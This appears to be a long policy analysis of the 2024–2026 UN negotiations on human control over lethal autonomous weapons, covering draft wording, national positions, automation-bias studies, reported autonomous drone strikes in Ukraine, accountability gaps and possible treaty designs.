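Russia endorses human control but leaves its forms and methods to each state. According to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, it wants people to control "the functioning of these weapon systems", whereas most of the other formulas concern attacks or their effects. Russia does not specify at what stage control is required, who is responsible for it or any minimum beyond existing law, so no outsider could show that a Russian weapon lacked the control that Russia says it supports.

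A working paper that China submitted in Geneva in 2022 distinguishes unacceptable from acceptable autonomous weapons but leaves the many weapons between the two unclassified. Unacceptable weapons have all of five traits: they are lethal, act without human intervention or control throughout the task, cannot be terminated once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by learning beyond what people expect. Acceptable weapons always remain under human control, and people can suspend them at any time. The first definition is so narrow that it may not cover any weapon an army would buy. The second is strict, since it would exclude any munition that flies on without a radio link.

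In September 2026 China again called human control the core issue and argued that it already includes judgement. Its proposed amendments mostly loosened the text. It wanted to keep the type of target as a limit on operations but found the references to duration and geographical scope too restrictive. It also asked that developers build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", according to the United Nations' afternoon transcript. This is a much weaker requirement than being able to suspend a weapon at any time.

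### The control paragraph from December to September

An earlier draft from the expert group, dated November 2024, would have banned weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's summary. The phrase was still unsettled in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chairman asked delegations that year whether it meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target.

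By December 2025 the separate ban had gone. The draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS stated that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). It then listed five measures that states "should" take:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and ethical considerations receive due regard;
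- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or deactivate itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

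Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chairman had moved the phrase from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part specific to autonomous weapons. This made the text tidier but also made it easier to argue that existing law does not require human control. Some observers at the January consultation wanted the text to require human control over a weapon's critical functions at all times. Others objected to the word "significantly", which would let a weapon that learns make smaller changes to its own mission.

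The adjective "context-appropriate" was dropped next. By the summer of 2026 the main sentence referred only to "human judgement and control", and a separate paragraph listed the factors that determine what is necessary in a particular case, such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. The United States, which had long complained that nobody had explained "context-appropriate", welcomed that paragraph as a chance to explain it. The July draft also omitted the limit to military objects. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored in a stricter form, covering only objects that are military by nature.

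On 1 September the chairman proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Some delegations had told him that "human" directly before "control" was ambiguous. Israel thought the old phrase could lead people to read it as continuous human control over the weapon's operation. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of an army's control over its weapons, and that the essential thing is human judgment about what the law requires.

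Opponents of the change feared that "human" would now apply only to "judgment". Pakistan pointed out that only people set a weapon's area, duration and target profile, and warned that "control" without "human" before it suggests that a machine could control itself (both UN transcripts from that day record this dispute). Egypt expected armies to treat a weapon as compliant because it had technical controls, with human judgement as an afterthought. This worry is reasonable given how the United States and Britain understand control, but both would still require a person to make the legal judgement. The new word order therefore does not by itself transfer that judgement to software.

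The chairman's second, more important change was a new sentence allowing people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that the weapon's use would comply with humanitarian law. New Zealand thought that an army could satisfy this merely by finding that the attack was lawful. Norway read it as suggesting that a determination before activation is enough, whereas the duty of constant care requires attackers to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan asked about a commander who decides diligently and in good faith but cannot restrain the weapon afterwards. Israel and the United States, by contrast, objected that the law does not require a specific determination at all.

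Ireland's proposed replacement would require people, however they exercise control, to retain the judgement needed to determine that the effects will comply with the law, and to have the capacity to act on that judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its purpose was to prevent a single decision before activation from replacing human judgement indefinitely. Ireland said that this did not mean constant direct control.

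Singapore replied that a crew defending against missiles has only seconds and could not intervene meaningfully. Finland observed that every weapon passes a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Germany, which generally favours strict human control, proposed deleting "throughout the operation of the system" because the words could imply constant oversight. Norway answered that people need the capacity only when the law calls for a judgement. That would deal with the air-defence case, where people make the judgement before the missiles arrive, but Ireland's sentence did not include this limit.

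The chairman also cut the reference to the number of engagements. Czechia supported the cut because a defence against many incoming threats may have to fire many times in a short period. Norway wanted the reference restored as a practical way to require a new authorisation from the commander. The chairman also made the text stricter by requiring a person to execute or authorise any change to the mission parameters, not only changes made while the weapon was "active in an operational context". Türkiye objected that a weapon under electronic attack may need to adapt without human approval.

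The group adopted its report three days later. According to the chairman's summary in the United Nations transcript, the adopted text requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", specifies how people exercise them, and lists relevant measures. The text therefore kept the reversed order and did not restore "context-appropriate".

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists further losses, which it attributes to pressure from Russia, the United States and others. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Moyes and the campaign regard several of these as parts of control. Human Rights Watch also complains that the text now covers only humanitarian law instead of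 all international law. Norway had read the phrase about armed conflict more broadly, as including human rights law wherever it applies in war.

### A swarm with no recall link

Suppose a commander releases a swarm of armed drones over a front-line district, set to attack armoured vehicles. The drones search for six hours and then disarm themselves. They have no communications link, so no one can recall them. At launch the roads are empty and the intelligence is good. In the fourth hour a local truce begins, residents drive their tractors out to the fields, and a tank crew tries to surrender.

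This swarm falls within the adopted text. According to the United Nations, the chairman stated for the record just before the adoption that a weapon counts as autonomous if the user gives it a category of targets and it chooses among them. If the commander had instead sent the drones against a specific column of tanks that officers had identified, the text would not cover them, whether or not they had a recall link.

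The ICRC reads existing law as already forbidding the release if the commander could not expect every strike over the six hours to be lawful. The formulas therefore matter mainly when the commander had good grounds to expect this at launch and the situation then changed.

Moyes's version of meaningful human control forbids the release because the swarm carries out one attack after another across a district, and nobody makes a new judgement between them. A government could reply that the six hours are a single attack, but Moyes wrote his safeguard to prevent that reading. Without his elements, the phrase "meaningful human control" would not settle whether the release is allowed.

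Ireland's sentence also forbids it, because after launch the commander may know about the truce but has no capacity to act on that knowledge. Norway's version, which expressly mentions reassessment when circumstances change, forbids it too. Germany's deletion makes the answer less certain, because a government could say that the commander gave effect to the judgement by setting the timer.

The 2023 version of the American directive would permit the swarm if senior officials approved it. The commander exercises judgement at launch, and the drones keep to a set time and area. The directive required a weapon to stop or seek further input if it could not stay within its limits, and the drones could still stop without a link. France would probably permit the swarm as a partially autonomous weapon, since a chain of command defines the mission. France accepts control that people exercise beforehand,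 although one could argue that the drones are completely outside human control once they are in the air. Russia's position permits the release whenever the state concerned considers the limits on time and area sufficient.

Britain's formula leaves the required level of human control to whoever judges the context. An officer might find a single decision at launch appropriate in an evacuated district but not in an inhabited one, and both conclusions would fit the formula.

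The December 2025 draft also does not settle the case, although it looks stricter. It called for a timely means of deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon deactivates itself, so a six-hour timer would be enough. The commander has restricted the area, the duration and the type of target, and armoured vehicles are military objects. The remaining question is whether anyone can adequately anticipate the swarm's effects in a place where people still live, which is almost the same test as under existing law.

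The adopted text is no clearer. Neither the chairman's summary nor the account by Human Rights Watch mentions Ireland's requirement of capacity. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the measure on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised beforehand. On that understanding, the release is permissible. Governments that wanted Ireland's requirement can still argue that a person whose control ends at launch does not control the attack.

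Under China's 2022 paper, the drones are not acceptable, because people cannot suspend them at any time. But they also do not meet the paper's definition of unacceptable weapons, because they do not evolve and may not kill indiscriminately. If China had secured its 2026 amendments, the text would not have mentioned the six hours or the size of the district.

### Whether flexible wording is worth its price

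The case for flexible wording is strongest for weapons that work very differently from the swarm. A rule that somebody must be able to intervene until impact would rule out a ship's defensive gun, and a cap on the number of engagements could leave the ship defenceless against the next missile. Flexible wording also makes agreement easier. Russia, the United States and China all joined the consensus in September, after the group's members had disagreed on the subject for a decade. Switzerland, which had wanted more, accepted the draft of 3 September as "a possible landing zone" and urged the others not to dilute it further, according to that day's United Nations transcript.

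The drawback is that each state judges its own weapons, so under the British and Russian formulas, a government that wanted the swarm would also decide whether its control over it was adequate. Egypt told the meeting that a text that no longer safeguards human judgement is not progress, however many states agree to it, and that it would be better to admit more work is needed.

In the same debate, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued that the level of judgement and control should always be sufficient, while the measures that achieve it may vary. "Appropriate levels" blurs this distinction because it lets the standard itself vary with the context. The ICRC delegation added that the measures in the draft were already flexible. They set no maximum area or time, and two of them required only that users be able to limit or deactivate a weapon, not that they do so every time. States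 could therefore have made the whole list obligatory and still applied it differently to a ship's gun and a swarm.

This answers the objection that strict wording cannot fit varied weapons, but the political obstacle remains. South Korea, Israel, Canada and Czechia all described the measures as examples or tools rather than cumulative duties, and the United States doubted that those on mission parameters and deactivation are always necessary. If deactivation is one option among several, the swarm's commander may choose the timer instead, or use neither. A rule requiring that someone be able to stop the drones when a truce begins would remove that choice, as the delegations that rejected Ireland's sentence understood.

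## Whether human control works in practice

Requiring that a person be able to stop a weapon does little good if that person accepts whatever the software proposes or has no time to think about the proposal. Jamming can also cut the person off from the weapon, and machine-learning software may behave differently in the field than in trials. The evidence on these problems comes mainly from survey experiments, mathematical models and a few poorly documented attacks.

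### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. Both errors have contributed to deaths. In 2003 two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people after the automated tracking and identification system failed. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of using the automated settings by default. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

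Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, and most received advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, operators given a brief introduction to AI could be more likely to rely too much on its advice than operators with no training.

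Those participants were civilians, and there has been little comparable research on armed forces. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 of the 529 cadets invited from West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the wing's taper, the wing tip and the tail, and practised five times without time pressure. They then classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst that the instructions described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

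| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| – when the advice came from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| – when it came from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| – when the source was thoroughly tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| – when the source was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates of change, 14% for the cadets and 23% for the civilians, but by either measure the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The cadets also responded to how well tested the source was, as a sensible user should, while the civilians hardly did. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted the advice more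 appropriately and that military education may help.

The difference may have less to do with bias than it seems. The civilians scored 52% in practice, where guessing would have given them 50%, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The cadets were better at the task and needed less help. They also took the test three years later, when people were more familiar with AI.

A more serious problem is that the advice in the test was wrong about half the time, and no army would field a system that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely, and a twelve-minute survey cannot reproduce that experience.

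### Too little time

Time pressure may make human oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful in practice", according to *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries. The best-known allegation concerns Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to search databases for suspected combatants. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, repeats reports that officers approved a system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified the person. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the most important human decision was the commanders' choice of a confidence threshold, which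 applied to many people at once.

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which combines images and other data to identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran.

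Careful review can still be possible at such a pace. Giving each of 1,000 targets thirty minutes of one person's attention would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. For planned strikes, the time available for judgement therefore depends largely on staffing. An army that uses software to replace 2,000 people with 20 also loses the people who could have checked the software. Extra staff would not help a ship's crew that has only seconds to stop a missile.

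### Measuring a person's contribution

An officer who must approve every strike has a duty to decide, but may have hardly any influence on what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, call the duty "role responsibility" and the influence "causal responsibility", and propose a way to measure the influence. Let *Y* be the software's verdict on an object (target or not) and *Z* the outcome (strike or no strike). The person's share is

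Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z*|*Y*) / H(*Z*).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability *q*, it equals −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*), which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. H(*Z*) is an observer's uncertainty about whether a strike will follow. H(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the software's verdict. In the model, this remaining uncertainty must come from the person.

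Suppose the software labels half of all objects as targets and the officer overrules target and non-target verdicts equally often. If the officer overrules one verdict in ten, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits out of a possible one, so the officer's share is 47%. The share falls to 8% if the officer overrules one verdict in a hundred, and to zero if the officer never overrules the software.

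Douer and Meyer then model an ideal operator, who knows exactly how good the software is, has separate evidence and weighs everything rationally. The operator's share depends mainly on sensitivity, which is how well the person and the software can each tell targets from other objects. If they are equally sensitive and both perform well, the person contributes 40–60%. The share falls below 20% when the software is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. Because the model ignores time, the result is the same whether the operator has to approve each strike or can only veto it.

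A sensible operator defers more to better software, so these results don't depend on bias or laziness, and training cannot remove the effect. If the operator weighs mistakes very differently from the designers, the share rises again, to 40–50% even with software three times as sensitive. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile", and warn that such demands may expose operators to blame for outcomes they barely influenced.

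Their measure captures how much influence an officer has over the outcome, but not whether the officer uses it well. An officer who decided every case by tossing a coin would score 100%, because the outcome would not depend on the software's verdict. One who overruled a single verdict in a thousand would score about 1%, even if that saved a hospital. The model also leaves out the people who chose the software, the area and the threshold for a strike. The measure is therefore a poor guide to human control as a whole, but it is useful for checking an approval step. If an army's records show that officers almost never disagree with the software, an inspector should ask whether they have any information that the software lacks.

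### Lost communications

Approval and supervision both depend on a working link to the drone, and armies in Ukraine constantly jam each other's drones. To cope with jamming, the operator usually picks a target and machine vision keeps the drone on it. Russia's Tyuvik drone, which went into serial production in May 2025, works this way, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, both armies have used machine vision at scale only for this last stage of an attack.

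Ukraine said the drones it sent against Russian aircraft used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal, according to a report that the Institute for the Study of War quotes in *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. Whether the drones were autonomous weapons depends on whether an operator had already chosen the aircraft as targets.

Without a link to the weapon, people have to rely on the decisions they made before launch. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that such weapons may also leave no video or operator logs, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. An onboard recorder would help only if it survived the explosion.

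### Machine learning outside its training conditions

The quality of decisions made before launch depends on how accurately people can predict the weapon's behaviour. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) explain that predictions about machine learning fail because performance often drops sharply when conditions differ from the training data, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant. For example, a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert.

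Testing can make this worse. Suppose engineers train a weapon on data from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe, and keep adjusting it until it performs well there. Those adjustments may make it perform badly in the tropics, even though its training included tropical data. Users may not notice, because they cannot see the basis for the system's decisions.

In the earlier calculation about tractors, an error rate of 1% gave a 2% chance of a false engagement over one square kilometre. If the error rate rises to 10% in unfamiliar terrain, the chance becomes 19%. Limiting the area still reduces the risk, but the commander chose the limit using the 1% rate. More trials do not solve this, because their results apply only to the conditions tested. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 3,000 trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate under those conditions is below about one in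 1,000.

Armed forces can also think through unfamiliar situations in advance. In July 2026 UNIDIR launched a compendium of scenarios about possible uses of autonomous weapons and the difficulty of complying with humanitarian law. Lopez Conte (2026) introduced it in *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*. Such exercises can reveal problems that a test range would miss, but only if someone thought to include those problems in the scenarios.

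### The swarm near Bakhmut

The first reported case of fully autonomous drones killing soldiers rests on the account of one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center. He told New Scientist that in a 2024 trial, ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut, switched to a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever their software found in a set area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers.

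So nobody watched the drones kill anyone. The bodies make it plausible that the drones killed the soldiers, but this part of the front was heavily contested, and they could have died in other ways. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed his account. Some later accounts, including Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), change "a couple" to "at least two".

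The claimed capability is more plausible than the reported incident. Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal, and Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. But Meduza reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said Ukrainian forces are testing such weapons in Russian-occupied Crimea.

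If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, people chose the area, the time and the number of drones, but left almost everything else to the software. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Such a weapon would attack surrendering or wounded soldiers along with everyone else. Its use could be lawful only if the commander had good reason to believe that nobody protected by law would be in the area. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC supports, would prohibit it even then.

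### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is more physical evidence for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. A Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had been flying without an operator, citing findings by Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators who had examined the wreckage.

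According to Meduza's summary, the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and the fatal one flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the drones, with terrain images for navigation and code that showed what kinds of target the system would attack. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and the software then looked for propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

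The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was steering. The evidence about how the fatal drone chose its target is less direct. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, but Meduza points out that the article did not show the one that killed the three people. All the physical evidence came from one side in the war.

Even if the drone did select a tank, that choice probably did not cause the deaths. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get past a building near the station and exploded before it reached its target. It could have crashed in the same way if its operator had picked the tank. A person also chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and that was the most legally important decision. Unless the station was a military objective, for instance because it supplied the army, the attack was unlawful whichever tank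 the software selected.

### The school in Minab

In February 2026, at the start of the war, a far deadlier strike in Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. No one has reported that an autonomous weapon was involved. The American forces were using Maven, a decision-support system that leaves the choice of targets to people.

Accounts of the cause differ. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude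 had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Several of these accounts could be true together. Software can work exactly as designed while using an outdated file about a building, and an officer who sees only that file cannot discover the mistake. In Douer and Meyer's terms, that officer contributes nothing of their own. Ignored warnings would be a different kind of failure, because somebody would have had the right information and the organisation would not have acted on it.

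Humans formally approved the strike that killed children in Minab, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not apply to such a strike. Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead propose extra oversight for any system that needs machine learning to function and helps decide on lethal force, even if it only gives advice. By that test, Maven needs regulation more urgently than a simple radar-hunting munition.

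### The accountability gap

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, published his article three days before the November conference in Geneva. He argues that current law leaves nobody to punish when a weapon kills without human control. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. International criminal law requires intent, and the intent must relate to a specific attack.
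2. When a drone chooses its own target, its operators have selected only a category, so they do not intend any particular death.
3. Nobody can fully predict what a machine-learning system will do, so a death may be unforeseeable.
4. If the drone has no link, nobody can verify afterwards what it saw or attacked.
5. A commander whose drone unforeseeably kills civilians is therefore unlikely to face prosecution.

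The usual reply, which he cites from the law professor Michael Schmitt, is that whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for it, including for the precautions before the attack. States are also responsible for the conduct of their armed forces, whether or not any soldier had criminal intent.

The reply defeats the second step in many cases. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, people intend a consequence if they know it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who sent Kokhanovskyy's drones into an inhabited village, knowing that they kill everything they see, could not plead that the software chose the victims. The operators in Zaporizhzhia likewise chose the petrol station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths but does not consider that attacking the station may itself have been a crime.

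The third step describes a narrower problem. The ICRC reads the law as forbidding commanders to use a weapon whose effects they cannot predict, but carelessness is not always a war crime. A careless commander may therefore escape criminal liability, as would the blameless operator in Crootof's example. Criminal law has a similar gap for ordinary weapons, and autonomous weapons would widen it if they made unforeseen deaths more common.

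The fourth step is the strongest, because it also undermines the reply. A court cannot hold a commander or a state responsible without evidence of what happened. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned a great deal because some of the drones failed to explode and nobody had encrypted the computer, but an army could easily correct both problems.

According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the expert group's September text does not close the gap. It covers control before and during deployment, but once jamming cuts the link, only what people did before launch matters for liability. The text also assigns no responsibility to manufacturers. He therefore wants a treaty with enforceable obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. Unlike a requirement of human control, such rules would apply after control has failed. They resemble Crootof's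 "war torts" because compensation would not depend on anyone's intent.

Company liability would be hard to apply to his own example. In practice, Ukrainian courts cannot reach the drone's Russian manufacturer. Nvidia is easier to sue, but it makes a general-purpose computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The company says it does not sell the computer in Russia, and it told The New York Times that it cannot track resales. State liability looks more promising, although few courts can try a state that does not accept their jurisdiction.

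His broader claim that the human soldier who makes a deliberate choice is "becoming an obsolete legal fiction" goes too far. People selected the station in Zaporizhzhia, reportedly selected the area near Bakhmut, and approved the targets in Iran.

### Whether autonomy could reduce civilian harm

If human control often works badly, less of it might sometimes save lives. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, was wrong even though the ship's computer was right. Douer and Meyer expect that future weapons will "almost certainly" outperform people at distinguishing combatants from non-combatants and at estimating the risk to civilians. The Ukrainian developer Yaroslav Azhnyuk told the BBC that a computer-guided system can be more perceptive and agile than a person and can see a target sooner. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* adds that Ukrainian developers are cautious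 about relying entirely on AI.

The claim is most convincing for interceptors that shoot down attack drones, the main subject of the BBC's discussion. These interceptors protect civilians, and their targets carry no people. There is no good combat evidence either way for attacks on the ground. The Bakhmut trial does not support the claim, since the drones reportedly did not distinguish between people.

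A lower error rate would not guarantee fewer deaths. If software misidentified targets a third as often as pilots do, but was so cheap that the army carried out ten times as many attacks, the number of mistakes would more than triple.

Much of the benefit does not require autonomy. Software that is better than a pilot at recognising children could have the power to cancel the pilot's strike but not to start one. An army that wanted the technology mainly to protect civilians could build it that way, although false alarms would sometimes spare real targets.

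## What a binding treaty would contain and why none has been agreed

No treaty requires human control over autonomous weapons. In July 2024 the UN Secretary-General called on governments to conclude one by 2026. The treaty he proposed would prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. By December 2026 governments had not even agreed to open negotiations, although most of those at the Geneva conference wanted to.

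### Three designs for a treaty

*Considering a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons* (Trumbull, 2024) sorts possible treaties into three designs. A treaty could prohibit a category of weapon, impose a duty such as meaningful human control, or require procedures such as testing and legal review. Trumbull, a law professor and former US State Department lawyer, considers the procedural design the most promising.

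Most disarmament treaties prohibit a category of weapon. Trumbull doubts that this would work for autonomous weapons because autonomy is a capability, not a type of weapon. One missile may navigate by itself but leave the choice of target to a pilot, while another also selects its own target, and neither is dangerous merely because it is autonomous. Even a weapon that cannot distinguish tanks from tractors may be lawful in an empty desert. This is a strong objection to a ban on autonomy as such, but a weaker one to a ban based on what a weapon is designed to detect. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention did not need to define autonomy to prohibit anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines designed to explode at "the presence, proximity or contact of a person".

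A duty of human control can apply to weapons with any degree of autonomy, so it avoids the problem of categories. The United States and a minority of other states object that control is only one way to comply with the law, and that nobody really controls an anti-vehicle mine once it is in the ground. Yet Trumbull notes that the United States and nine other countries have proposed that states may develop autonomous weapons only if people can anticipate and control the effects of an attack, as the circumstances require. The dispute is therefore less about whether such a duty makes sense than about whether to put it in a treaty and how to word it.

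Even procedural duties would be new for several important military powers. The United States, India, Pakistan, Türkiye and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so no treaty requires them to review new weapons. A new treaty could also oblige armies to repeat the review before they use a weapon in a different environment, which might catch software that works in a forest but fails in a desert. Many governments have refused to settle for procedural duties because they fear that agreed procedures would make the weapons look legitimate. Their fear has some basis, because a state could carefully test and review drones like those in the Bakhmut trial and then approve them.

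The two-tier approach combines all three designs. Its first tier prohibits autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. The second regulates all others through duties of control, limits on use, and procedures such as reviews and training. A weapon whose targets nobody can predict would fall in the first tier, while a radar-hunting munition and a ship's defensive gun would fall in the second, probably with different limits. The ICRC describes the approach as widely supported and stresses that it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

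Much of this support depends on leaving the scope of the first tier undefined. If the tier covers only weapons that are already illegal because they are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering, it merely confirms existing law, and a state that rejects new law can accept it. If it also covers weapons that target people, it would outlaw some weapons that a commander could lawfully use today.

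### The ICRC's proposal, the campaign's elements and the September text

The ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots want the wider first tier. The expert group's September 2026 text, which has no legal force, is much more cautious. The table leaves out the detail of that text's paragraph on control.

| Subject | ICRC, 2026 | Campaign, 2019 elements | Expert group, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
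| Weapons covered | Those that select and apply force to targets without further human intervention | Those that select and engage targets on the basis of sensor data | Those capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life, without an operator's intervention |
| Weapons that target people | Banned | Banned | No ban among the elements the chairman listed |
| Unpredictable weapons | Banned | Banned if they always operate without meaningful human control | People must be able to understand the use and anticipated effects |
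| Other autonomous weapons | Limits on targets, area, duration and scale; only objects that are military by nature | Duties that secure meaningful human control | Control and human judgement, with a list of measures |
| Form | Treaty | Treaty | Undecided |

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari examines the September definition in the first row, which covers a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that merely helps. A military weather station, for instance, may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. The chairman said the new wording means the same as the old, but Sari disputes this. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm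 it and any of several launchers may fire, so the combination changes from one attack to the next. On a literal reading, a sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it can send data to one, and a state might then have to put it through a weapons review.

The definition also refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The December 2025 draft had specified that a weapon did not have to kill to be lethal. The change probably excludes few weapons, since a weapon only has to be capable of such an engagement and most explosive warheads are. But a government could argue that the definition excludes an interceptor built to hit uncrewed drones, or a device designed to injure rather than kill.

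The ban that the ICRC proposes depends on what a weapon's sensor searches for, not on whether the weapon kills people. A munition that searches for warships may remain legal even if it kills a hundred sailors, while a drone that searches for human shapes would be illegal even if it killed one soldier. This distinction has a practical basis, even if it can look arbitrary. A warship remains a military objective unless it surrenders, whatever its crew is doing, whereas a soldier becomes protected when wounded or surrendering, and a civilian may look much like a soldier through a heat sensor. Supporters add an ethical reason, that no machine should decide to kill a person. That argument has a limit, since the sailors killed by the anti-ship munition also die without anyone having chosen them.

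*Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog two weeks after the November conference, calls for states to return to a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

On 3 September, the expert group's chairman also deleted a paragraph that would have brought the group's text closer to a treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, he told delegates that some delegations could not accept the word "shall", because it is treaty language, but that replacing it with "should" risked turning existing legal duties into advice. He acknowledged that the paragraph might return in future negotiations. Austria regretted the loss of provisions on manufacturing and other matters. Armenia would have liked the draft to address the transfer of autonomous weapons and their diversion to other users.

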